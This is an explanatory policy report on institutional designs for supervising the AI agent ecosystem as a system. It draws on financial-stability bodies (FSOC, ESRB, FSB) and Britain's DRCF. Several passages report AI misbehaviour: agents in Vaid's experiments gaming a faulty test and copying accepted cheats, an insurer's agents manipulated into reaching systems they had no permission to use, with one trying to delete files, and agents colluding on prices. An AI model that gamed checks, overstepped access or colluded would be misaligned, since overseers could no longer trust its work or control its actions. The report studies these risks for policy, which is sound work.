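# Who should supervise AI agents as a system: institutional designs for an ecosystem-level supervisor

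## Why some propose a supervisor for the whole population of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by taking actions itself, such as using software, making payments or instructing other agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study of British and European regulation, says that agents differ from the chatbots they developed from because they choose and revise their own methods, can recruit other AI systems and tools as assistants, and act directly on outside systems. A company that hands its invoices to an agent may no longer have a clerk who approves each payment.

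Typically, a developer trains a large general model, a second company adapts it to a particular trade, and a third uses the resulting agent, often through an agent platform, which is a company or service that runs, hosts or connects large numbers of agents for others. The agent ecosystem consists of all deployed agents and the models, platforms, tools and services they depend on. As of December 2026, no public body has the job of supervising the ecosystem as a whole. The proposal to create such a body, or give the job to an existing one, rests on the claim that agents can fail collectively even if each one passes inspection.

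### An idea from banking

The claim comes from finance, where microprudential supervision aims to keep each firm sound and macroprudential supervision aims to keep the whole system stable. These aims can conflict. A bank that sells assets in a falling market is protecting itself, but if every bank does so at once, prices collapse and all of them are worse off. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set up bodies for macroprudential supervision, including the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the United States, the European Systemic Risk Board and the international Financial Stability Board.

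"Systemic risk" has the same origin. In finance, as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) recounts, it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. For agents it means the risk that failures spread or coincide so widely that the system stops providing services others rely on. (The EU AI Act uses the phrase more narrowly, for risks from highly capable models.)

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that AI governance is now roughly where bank regulation was before 2008. Tests for dangerous capabilities and the laboratories' own safety policies are microprudential because each concerns a single model or a single decision to release one. Mehta proposes an AI warning system for laboratories to use internally, which is not a design for supervising deployed agents, but the diagnosis applies to them too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*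 (2026) argues similarly, from an engineering perspective, that agents that are safe individually do not necessarily make a safe system, and that some failures become visible only across a whole population of agents or across several organisations.

### Three routes to joint failure

**A shared model or supplier.** Suppose 1,000 firms each run one agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. The failures could be independent, or all 1,000 agents could run on the same model, which has a 1% chance each month of a fault that makes them all fail.

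| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per month | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a month with no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 30 failures | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10<sup>2000</sup> | 1% |
| Average failures in the worst 5% of months | about 17 | 200 |

A regulator who inspected any one firm would find the same 1% monthly failure rate in both worlds, and the expected total number of failures is also the same. In the first world, about ten firms fail each month and their customers go elsewhere. In the second, almost every month passes without a failure, but about once in eight years all the firms fail together and customers have nowhere else to go.

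Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version. They work at the Federal Reserve, though the views are their own, and their monograph, dated August 2026 and posted in October, treats each agent's harm as the sum of its own errors and a shock common to all agents on the same model. As the number of agents grows, average harm in the worst $(1-\tau)$ share of outcomes approaches

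$$\frac{M p}{1-\tau} + \mu,$$

where $M$ is the harm per agent when the common shock strikes, $p$ is its probability (no greater than $1-\tau$) and $\mu$ is the average harm from agents' own errors. In the example with the shared fault, $M$ is 1, $p$ is 0.01, $\mu$ is 0 and $\tau$ is 0.95, which gives 0.2, or 200 agents in 1,000. The number of agents does not appear in the formula. With a million agents instead of 1,000, the bad-month average in the independent world falls from about 1.7% of agents to just over 1%. In the world with the shared fault it stays at 20%. Adding more copies of the same model as backup therefore buys no protection against a fault in that model.

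Shared dependencies of this kind have already failed without AI agents being involved. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that many large organisations run on their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost essential systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the repair, so staff had to fix them by hand. Each customer had made a sensible decision in buying well-regarded security software. The outage is good evidence for this first route, though it provides no evidence about how agents behave. A sceptic can also fairly argue that the system absorbed a common shock without a supervisor of its own, since most of the organisations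 were working again within days.

**Similar behaviour at the same moment.** Many agents can cause damage by making the same reasonable choice at once, even if none of them malfunctions. In a speech on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that heavier reliance on AI models in trading could produce herd-like behaviour that disrupts markets, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) adds the concern that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. Reed and colleagues expect agents with similar models and overlapping training data to converge on similar strategies without any collusion. Depositors have started bank runs for centuries without agreeing to, so Reed and colleagues go too far in maintaining that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional.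 Agents would, however, act faster than people and might resemble one another more closely.

The experimental evidence on herding is mixed. In a 2025 study reported by Nagaraj and Lee, Hansen and Lee repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, against 46–51% for the humans, and fell into cascades of imitation in at most 9% of decisions, against roughly 20%. Models explicitly instructed to maximise profit did begin to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so herding seems to depend a good deal on the operator's instructions. Nagaraj and Lee also conjecture that agents may rely on one another more heavily in stressful conditions. If so, they would move together even if every agent ran on a different model. No experiment has yet tested this conjecture.

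**Contagion from agent to agent.** Agents increasingly read each other's output and call each other as tools, so a fault or compromise in one can spread to others. Nagaraj and Lee model this spread with the mathematics of epidemics. In their model, each agent has on average $c$ links to others, and a compromise crosses each link with probability $q$. The outcome depends on the product $\beta = cq$. If $\beta$ is below 1, an outbreak dies out after a few agents. If it is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share $S$ of all agents, where $S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$. For example, with four links per agent and a 20% chance of crossing each, $\beta$ is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. If the chance is 50%, $\beta$ is 2 and a large outbreak can reach about 80% of agents.

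Dividing the agents into ten sealed groups would cap an outbreak that starts in one place at about 8% of the agents, although an attacker who could start one in every group would undo the benefit. Unlike ordinary software, agents can also spread an outbreak by persuasion, when one agent asks another to do something and gives a plausible reason. The model adds this channel to the technical one. A network with a technical $\beta$ of 0.8 and a persuasion $\beta$ of 0.4 looks safe on either measure alone, but the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak could reach almost a third of the agents. These figures only illustrate the formula. Nobody has measured $c$ or $q$ for real agents, and the monograph describes its own parameters as illustrative too.

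### Evidence that behaviour spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 laboratory experiments to test whether agents pick up misconduct from one another. They used six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording each one's design, sample size and predictions before running it. "Reward hacking" means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fool the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

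In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching cheats reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated.

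A further experiment used networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one persistent cheater. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after the same number of rounds.

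This design gives strong evidence of cause, because the models and the rule against cheating stayed fixed while only the record changed. An inspector who tested each agent on its own would have recorded 7% and missed the effect of the record. The experiments also suggest that the platform is as much a source of the problem as the agents. In the first round of the team experiment, before there was anything to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

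The results are much weaker evidence about agents at work in the economy. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one arises in practice. All the tasks were coding problems with one faulty test. The first 14 experiments, including the networks, used a single OpenAI model. The 256 agents in a network therefore shared a supplier as well as a conversation, and these experiments don't show how far a habit would spread between different firms' agents. The comparison of 44% with 2% is also weaker evidence than the comparisons in the team experiments, because chance and the course of the outbreak, rather than the experimenter, mostly determined which agents ended up beside a cheater. Cheating also did not always spread or persist. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted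 cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### What existing rules miss

Reed and colleagues looked at four bodies of law: British rules for online platforms, data protection, British financial regulation and the EU AI Act. The first three put responsibility mainly on the firm that uses the AI, on the assumption that it can know and control the risks. That assumption is weaker for agents, because a bank that uses a model may not know its flaws, the developer who knows them does not know how the bank will use it, and some risks come only from the combination. On systemic risk, they find that traditional outsourcing rules do not adequately address a whole sector's reliance on a few cloud and model providers, and that macroprudential instruments concentrate on human failure and omit failures that emerge when agents interact. *Artificial Intelligence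 and Systemic Risk* (2026) identifies a similar gap in financial stress tests, which test economic scenarios but not what happens if many AI models go wrong in the same way.

Finance has a partial answer. The EU directly oversees critical technology suppliers to financial firms, and in Britain the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year. A month later, Nagaraj and Lee found no regime that yet treated the developer of a general AI model as a critical supplier in this sense. Other sectors have less developed arrangements. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to piece systemic risks together from many firms' reports, and suggest that the law might require the major AI providers to do the analysis instead. Microsoft,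 one of those providers, funded their research, which readers may want to consider when weighing this suggestion.

The monograph argues that firms will not solve this problem on their own, because each will spend on preventing the harm that comes back to it but too little on preventing the harm it passes on to others. The shortfall grows with the firm's reach through the network. Convening the firms would not help, since in the model each is already doing what is best for itself whatever the others do. Someone must therefore either cut links in the network or impose a minimum level of prevention. Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that no amount of monitoring removes the common, irreversible part of the risk, so a supervisor must act in advance by limiting shared dependence or taking dangerous abilities away from agents. Their conclusion assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible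 action before it completes. That assumption fails for a payment that waits an hour for approval, and in the monograph's terms the delay would count as prevention.

None of this proves that the task needs a new institution. A bank regulator could limit banks' reliance on one model without anyone's help. It could not see that hospitals, telephone companies and tax offices rely on the same model, and it would have no authority over them if it did. The design question is therefore which public body should watch over the agent ecosystem as a whole, with what information and what powers. Five answers are on offer:

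- A council could bring the existing regulators of banking, health, communications, data protection and other fields to one table, much as the FSOC does for finance.
- A dedicated AI agency could take on the whole task under a statute of its own.
- A body that the industry pays for could write and enforce the rules, with a public regulator overseeing it.
- The AI safety and security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and mostly cannot give orders, could grow into supervisors of deployed agents.
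- The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, could extend its work from models to the agents that run on them.

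## How the FSOC, the ESRB and the FSB are built

The proposal for a council of existing regulators is modeled on the American FSOC. The FSOC, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) and the international Financial Stability Board (FSB) were all set up in 2009 or 2010. Ordinary regulators and central banks, not these bodies, supervise firms day to day. The three bodies differ mainly in how much they can require of those authorities.

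### Why governments created them, and who sits on them

The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) describes two weaknesses in American regulation before 2008. Each federal agency watched its own part of finance, so all of them could miss a threat to the whole system. Some of the firms whose troubles deepened the crisis, such as the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, did not face federal supervision comparable to a bank's. Some observers wanted a single regulator for systemic risk, but Congress chose a council in Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and gave it a limited power to bring non-banks under stricter supervision.

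The council's founding provision, *Financial Stability Oversight Council established* in the U.S. Code, gives ten people one vote each. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, and the other voters are the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an insurance expert whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Three state regulators and the directors of the Treasury's offices for insurance and financial research attend without a vote. The agency heads vote as individuals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, makes its own rules by a majority of its commissioners, but its chair alone decides how to vote on the council. In practice, the Treasury secretary sets the agenda, although a majority of members can call a meeting.

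In Europe, a group of experts led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reported in February 2009 that supervisors had focused on individual firms and neglected the system as a whole. It proposed a new council to warn about risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), last amended in October 2025, created the ESRB and still governs it.

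The ESRB's General Board has 37 votes. The president of the European Central Bank (ECB), who chairs the board, and the ECB's vice-president have one each. So do the 27 national central banks, though some countries may send another authority instead. The other eight votes belong to the chairs of the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities, the four leaders of the board's advisory committees, and the European Commission. Central bankers can therefore hold 29 votes, enough to carry any decision, while most national supervisors attend without a vote. No member may hold a post in a national government or in the financial industry, whereas a cabinet member runs the American council.

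The FSB was a response to a different failure. Losses in 2008 crossed borders easily, but finance ministries, central banks and supervisors met mainly in the Financial Stability Forum, which had grown out of the G7 and left out China, India and other large emerging economies. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, called for a wider membership. At their London summit in April 2009 they re-established the forum as the FSB, with what Brookings (2016) describes as an expanded mandate.

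The FSB's members are individual authorities rather than governments. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) lists finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and territories, along with the ECB and the European Commission. International institutions such as the IMF also belong, as do the committees that write international standards for banking, insurance and securities. Larger economies have more seats in the plenary, the FSB's only decision-making body, but the plenary decides by consensus, so extra seats bring no extra votes. The plenary picks a chair from its own representatives for a three-year term, renewable once. The current chair is Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England.

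### Their powers compared

| | FSOC | ESRB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Identify and respond to threats to US financial stability, including threats from outside finance | Macroprudential oversight of the EU financial system | Assess weaknesses in the global financial system and coordinate policy |
| Power to obtain data | From member agencies and, through a research office, from banking groups and other financial companies | From EU and national authorities, normally in aggregate form; not from firms | No right to demand data; members exchange it |
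| Power to designate | Can designate non-bank financial companies and payment, clearing and settlement systems | None | None in law, but publishes a yearly list of systemically important banks |
| International role | Monitors foreign and international rules and advises Congress | Coordinates with the IMF, the FSB and authorities outside the EU | Brings national authorities together and monitors whether they keep their commitments |

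**Mandate.** The American statute explicitly covers risks "that could arise outside the financial services marketplace", so a failure at an AI company would qualify if it threatened financial stability. The European wording is narrower and refers to risks from developments within the financial system, but the ESRB has interpreted it broadly. In 2021 it recommended that European authorities set up a framework for coordinating their response to a major cyber incident, which could easily begin outside finance. Neither mandate covers the harm a faulty model does to a hospital or a tax office, unless the fault also endangers the financial system.

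Only the FSOC has a way to compel firms to provide information. It can direct the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a Treasury office that can subpoena data, to collect information from banking groups and other financial companies. The council must first use information that is already public or held by its members.

The ESRB has to go through other authorities to get data from banks. Suppose it wanted to know which European banks run payment agents on the same AI model. It would first ask the European Banking Authority, which would normally supply totals that don't identify any bank. To get the names, the ESRB would have to explain why each bank's data mattered to the financial system, and the banking authority could send the request back once for more justification. Even then, the ESRB would get the names only if the authorities had lawful access to them. If no supervisor had ever asked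 the banks this question, the ESRB could not ask them itself.

The 2025 amendment makes it easier for authorities to share information they already have, but it does not address information that no authority has collected. The ESRB must now share data on request with other financial authorities that are legally entitled to it. By November 2027, it must also report to the Commission on the remaining legal obstacles to such exchanges.

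The FSOC could not designate a general AI developer, even if every bank in the country ran its agents on that developer's models. Dodd-Frank allows the council to designate a non-bank only if the company is predominantly financial, which means that at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities. The council could still recommend that banking regulators limit banks' reliance on one supplier.

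Neither the FSOC nor the ESRB is on the member list in the FSB's charter, last amended in 2018, but some of their members are. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC represent the United States, and the ECB and the Commission represent the EU. The FSOC and the ESRB therefore influence international policy mostly through officials who also sit on the FSB.

### How the FSOC designates a company

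To designate a company, the council first assesses whether distress at the company, or the scale, concentration or interconnectedness of its activities, could threaten the stability of the American financial system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the statute lists eleven factors to consider, including how much the company borrows, its dealings with other large financial firms, and how much households and businesses depend on it for credit. The last factor covers any other risk the council considers relevant.

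If the council proposes to designate the company, it has a limited period to argue against the proposal at a hearing. The final decision requires two-thirds of the votes, including the Treasury secretary's. With all ten seats filled, that means seven votes, so the secretary alone or any four members can block a designation.

Once the council designates a company, the Federal Reserve supervises it and writes the stricter standards. The council can only recommend what they should be. The company has 30 days to sue, and the court may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that in principle leaves the council considerable room for judgement. The council must review every year whether the company still poses a threat, and it can lift the designation by the same two-thirds vote. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014 and has had none on its list since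 2018.

The council can also designate the systems through which banks and traders pay each other and complete their trades. This takes the same vote but has milder consequences. A designated clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades, keeps its existing regulator but faces tighter rules on risk management. In return, it gets access to the Federal Reserve's accounts and payment services. It cannot challenge its designation in court. This kind of designation is perhaps the closer parallel for an agent platform, because it covers a service that others depend on and leaves the existing regulator in charge.

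### How an ESRB warning or recommendation travels

An ESRB warning draws attention to a significant risk. A recommendation goes further by proposing a remedy and setting a timetable for it. The regulation sets out the route:

1. **Preparation.** A steering committee of 14 members reviews the documents before they reach the General Board. Two advisory committees, one of outside experts and one mainly of officials, can provide analysis.
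2. **Vote.** Two-thirds of the voting members must be present, which means 25 of 37. A warning needs a simple majority of those present, and a recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast. With only 25 members present and all of them voting, 13 could issue a warning and 17 a recommendation.
3. **Delivery.** The document goes to the public authorities that can act on it. These may be the EU itself, member states, supervisors, or the authorities that deal with failing banks. The European Parliament, the Council of the EU (where national ministers meet), the Commission and the three European supervisory authorities receive confidential copies at the same time.
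4. **Publication.** The board may make the document public by a separate two-thirds vote, after giving the Council enough notice to react. The addressees may then publish their own response.
5. **Reply.** Whoever receives a recommendation must tell the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what it has done, and must justify anything it has not done.
6. **Assessment.** If the ESRB finds that an addressee has neither followed the recommendation nor adequately justified its inaction, it informs the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant European supervisory authorities. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present this finding, and the addressee may ask to take part in the discussion.

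The fifth step is usually called "act or explain". The addressee has a legal duty to respond, which it can meet without complying. For example, if the ESRB recommended a limit on how much of a bank's work may depend on one AI model, a national supervisor could reply that its banks already have tested ways of working without their AI systems, and that a limit would add cost without adding safety. If the ESRB accepted this reasoning, the matter would end there. If not, the supervisor would face embarrassment and perhaps a hearing, but no fine or order.

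The regulation applies "act or explain" only to recommendations, not to warnings. The ESRB can't address either to a private company. If the ESRB were concerned about an AI developer's model, its warning or recommendation would affect the developer only if a public authority with power over the developer or its customers decided to act.

### How the FSB works without law

The FSB has even less legal authority. Its charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* describes it as a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, hosted by the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. It still gets its members to adopt common rules, mainly through the way they agree to them.

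Because the plenary works by consensus, a member authority has usually accepted a standard before anyone asks it to apply the standard at home. The plenary's participants are central bank governors, heads of supervisory agencies and deputy finance ministers, or their immediate deputies. They can often change domestic rules themselves, or at least start the process. Under the charter, member jurisdictions also commit to implementing international financial standards, undergoing periodic peer reviews and taking part in monitoring. The FSB reports publicly on how far they have kept these commitments, and it reports regularly to the G20's ministers and leaders. A country that falls behind has to explain itself to the governments it made the agreement with.

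Each November since 2011, the FSB has published a list of global systemically important banks, usually about 30 of them. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, supplies the scoring system. The system scores each bank on its size, cross-border activity, links with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard its services would be to replace. Banks are grouped into bands by score, and higher bands call for more extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

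For the banks on the list, the extra capital requirement runs from 1% to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. No bank is in the top band of 3.5%, which exists to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets in the 1.5% band would need another $15 billion of capital. The FSB cannot compel the bank to hold it, but Federal Reserve rules require it of an American bank and EU law requires it of a French one. The list therefore works much like a designation, except that its legal force comes from each jurisdiction's own rules.

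Because the FSB works by consensus, a determined member can delay or weaken a standard. Its standards also depend on members having suitable powers at home, and the FSB chose its members for their responsibility for financial stability. They could use existing banking law to carry out an agreement on how banks use AI, but they would have no such route for an agreement about agents in hospitals or telephone networks.

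### What the three have done about AI

All three bodies have taken up AI since late 2025, but only as it affects finance, and none is trying to supervise AI agents in general.

The FSOC has so far leaned towards encouraging the adoption of AI. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced its AI Innovation Series at the council's meeting on 11 December 2025. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, the programme brings together financial institutions, technology firms, regulators and specialists to find the most valuable uses of AI and ways to expand them while keeping institutions safe and sound. A roundtable on 4 March 2026 dealt with strategy and governance, and the programme also covers cybersecurity and financial stability. Such meetings may help regulators understand the technology better, but they do not use the council's formal powers over data or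 designation.

The most detailed diagnosis comes from the ESRB's scientific committee. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, published in December 2025, four economists start from five familiar sources of financial crises:

- institutions that owe money at short notice but hold assets they can't sell quickly;
- many firms exposed to the same loss;
- close links between firms;
- services that nobody else can provide;
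- heavy borrowing.

They then list eleven features of AI that can make these worse, from most to least important. The first three are the difficulty of monitoring AI systems, concentration among a few providers, and the widespread use of similar models. The next three are excessive trust in AI, its speed, and its opacity, which can also help people conceal information. The last five are malicious use, false output, reliance on past data that may not prepare a model for rare events, unsettled legal responsibility, and complexity that could set off a run when users discover a flaw.

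Two items on the list, concentration and the use of similar models, closely match two of the ways agents could fail together. The list does not separately include the direct spread of a fault from one agent to another. The ranking is the economists' judgement, not a measurement, so the exact order deserves less weight than the list itself. The economists also describe a chain of events that no financial supervisor could fully track, in which an AI system running an energy grid or a telecoms network fails, digital payments and trading stop, and a financial crisis follows. They note that the main AI developers are outside the reach of financial supervisors.

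Their proposals mostly adapt tools that financial authorities already have. Authorities could adjust requirements for capital and cash-like assets, strengthen the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, update the rules on market abuse, and change the terms of central banks' emergency lending. Labels could tell customers which financial products use AI. Providers and users could be required to bear some of the losses they cause and to show that they are sophisticated enough to use the technology. Supervisors would need better computing resources, more expert staff and closer cooperation across borders. The economists want further analysis before anyone adopts these measures. No authority has to follow the proposals or explain why it hasn't, because they are advice from a committee and not a recommendation that the General Board has voted on.

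The FSB has addressed agents more directly. On 10 June 2026 it opened a consultation on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which sets out twelve practices for financial institutions. The FSB notes that some of them can matter more for the risks that come from agents' autonomy. Four practices concern how a whole institution governs AI: the board's strategy, clear responsibilities, a system for managing risk, and the ability to adapt. Six deal with a particular use of AI and cover the first risk assessment, the choice of model, data quality, the ability to explain results, testing, and human oversight. The last two cover cyber risks and dependence on outside suppliers.

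Financial firms were already using agents by then. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption of agentic AI, and some 23% said they were scaling it up or transforming their business with it. Typical uses were fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. These figures show that agents are widespread, but not how many of them run on the same model or how badly a bank would cope without them.

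The FSB published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. In one case study, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

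The twelve practices are voluntary, and the FSB does not present them as an international standard. They are also largely microprudential. Each institution is supposed to consider its own dependence on suppliers, including concentration in the supply chain, but a bank could follow all twelve and still use the same model as every other bank. Looking for dependencies shared across institutions would be a separate task for the authorities, who could combine the records of AI use that the FSB recommends, if institutions keep them.

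When the FSB (2026) opened the consultation, it acknowledged that it had not designed the practices for the newest risks from frontier models, the most capable AI systems, although some of the practices would help. Bailey addressed those risks on 31 August in the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. According to a summary from the FSB (2026), he noted the models' growing autonomy and considered their effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern. He wrote that financial firms and the technology companies they depend on need to be able to recover from attacks. He also warned that heavy borrowing and optimism about AI could make a fall in the markets worse, a danger that comes from investment in AI companies rather than from what agents do.

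His main request to governments was to prioritise support for the safe release and deployment of frontier models. Most of the FSB's members are finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, which have little authority over that. The European Commission is an exception because it also houses the AI Office.

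## The case for a council of existing regulators

A hospital that uses an AI agent to book appointments already has a regulator, as does a bank that uses one to approve refunds or a phone company that uses one to handle complaints. Each regulator knows what harm a mistake can do in its field and already has the power to investigate the firm. It will probably first encounter agents as a new tool in a firm it already supervises. On this view, regulators mainly lack a reliable way to notice what their cases have in common and act on it. A council could provide one without waiting for a new agency to hire staff and learn about a dozen industries.

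### Who makes this argument

The fullest official version comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found the existing framework sound. The framework applies to activities rather than to types of company, so anyone who carries out a regulated activity needs the FCA's permission, whether a bank, a technology company or a dentist. Firms that responded to the review wanted to know how the current rules apply to AI and didn't ask for a different system. Because Britain has neither a dedicated AI regulator nor a cross-sector AI law, Mills called coordination between sector regulators "an imperative".

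Mills was writing about retail finance and started from Britain's existing institutions. The review is therefore stronger evidence that regulators need to cooperate than that cooperation would outperform a new agency.

Taylor Owen, who studies technology policy at McGill University, reached a similar position from outside government. In 2026, Owen told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI expertise would probably end up in different regulators, each suited to the systems and sectors it oversees, though Canada could instead create a single body for many kinds of AI, as an earlier privacy bill would have done (evidence reproduced on openparliament.ca). For consumer products, Owen preferred rules like those already drafted for social media. Owen said risks to the health or financial system needed fundamentally different treatment, and that both systems had their own authorities. This is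 mostly a forecast, and while it gives a reason to keep regulators separate, it leaves open who would spot a fault common to all their sectors.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, is less confident in the existing rules. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that nobody could realistically expect a human to check every action. But the remedies Breeden discussed rely on existing authorities. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets, to learn which features of an agent's design produce herding. That work could also explore whether markets need a switch to halt all trading if faulty models cause a meltdown. In April, Breeden had rejected a parliamentary committee's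 complaint that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

Breeden's most immediate worry was cyber attacks, which give regulators a concrete reason to cooperate. AI is uncovering many flaws in software, and attackers can exploit any that aren't fixed. Breeden wanted repairs to happen quickly across finance, its technology suppliers, energy and telecoms, which no financial regulator can arrange alone.

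Mills also expects existing rules to come under strain as agents gain independence. The rules should keep working while AI serves as a tool, works alongside someone or makes recommendations. The strain comes when AI prepares actions for a person to approve, or acts continuously while a person only watches the results. Those last two uses are the closest to what defines an agent, so Mills is least confident in the current framework where a council for agents would rely on it. Both Mills and Breeden want closer cooperation, but neither calls for a council with votes.

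### How Britain's forum works

British regulators have cooperated in this way since June 2020, when three of them set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The founders were the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. The FCA became a full member in April 2021.

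The forum is based on an agreement between its members, and no statute gives it powers or duties. Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the four chief executives meet every quarter, elect one of themselves as chair for a year and publish an annual plan of work by the end of April. They appoint a separate chief executive to run the forum day to day. Decisions on the plan, the budget and new members must be unanimous, and even a unanimous decision cannot direct or compel a member. The members normally split the costs equally. A member that wants to leave must give at least three months' notice and stay until the end of the current plan if that is later.

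The DRCF had a small core team of 16 people in 2024/25, with back-office help, especially from Ofcom (DRCF, 2025). The members lend experts to each project, and a senior official from one of the members is accountable for the result.

### What it has done about agents

The most useful part of the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a worked example. A large retailer gives its customers an AI assistant that can recommend products, place orders, apply discounts and issue refunds. All four regulators could take an interest:

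- The ICO might ask how the assistant decides who gets credit or a loyalty discount, because the law can require meaningful human involvement in such decisions.
- The FCA's rules could apply if the assistant recommends store credit or insurance.
- Ofcom might have to treat the assistant as a search service if it looks through several websites for alternatives. The retailer would then have to assess the risk that users encounter illegal content or content harmful to children.
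- The CMA could examine whether customers get the refunds they are owed, whether the contract terms are fair, and whether the assistant's activities amount to collusion with competitors.

The four regulators agree that existing law covers agents and that an agent's independence does not reduce the firm's responsibility. They also have ways to observe agents early. The FCA, for example, runs a programme in which it works with firms as they put AI systems into use. This supports the claim that regulators already hold relevant powers. The retailer example, however, concerns one assistant at one firm. If 500 retailers ran the same assistant on the same model, each regulator could still ask about credit, refunds or data, but none would be responsible for asking what would happen if all 500 assistants stopped on the same day.

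The DRCF comes closest to that question when it discusses collusion. In laboratory experiments, agents based on language models have kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. The DRCF suggests that regulators and firms may need new tools to detect such behaviour across a network of agents, but building them isn't among its listed next steps. Its research on future technology in 2026/27 will cover user interfaces, consumer robotics and consumers' everyday experience. The DRCF (2026) also plans to study consumers' attitudes to AI risks, review the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and coordinate its members' research agendas.

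Firms can put a question to several regulators at once. From April 2024 the DRCF ran a year-long pilot that gave innovators free, informal advice on matters involving at least two of its members. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports 30 applications, with full answers for nine firms and some help for another 11. One regulator led each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve it. Firms said the advice helped them understand the rules, and one made Britain a priority market after receiving it. A successor service began in October 2025 with agents as its first subject (DRCF, 2026).

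Such a forum can't settle a real conflict between its members' duties. Suppose the FCA wanted a bank to keep everything its payment agent had read before acting, so the bank could show it had treated customers properly. The ICO might object that this record held more personal data than the purpose required. The two could use the forum to publish joint guidance that satisfied both laws, perhaps by telling banks to delete most of the record after a year. If they couldn't agree, the forum could not choose between them, and the bank might have to wait for a court or Parliament.

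The forum also could not order a model developer to reveal which firms depend on it. A member would have to use its own powers, for the purposes its statute allows.

### A looser agreement in Australia

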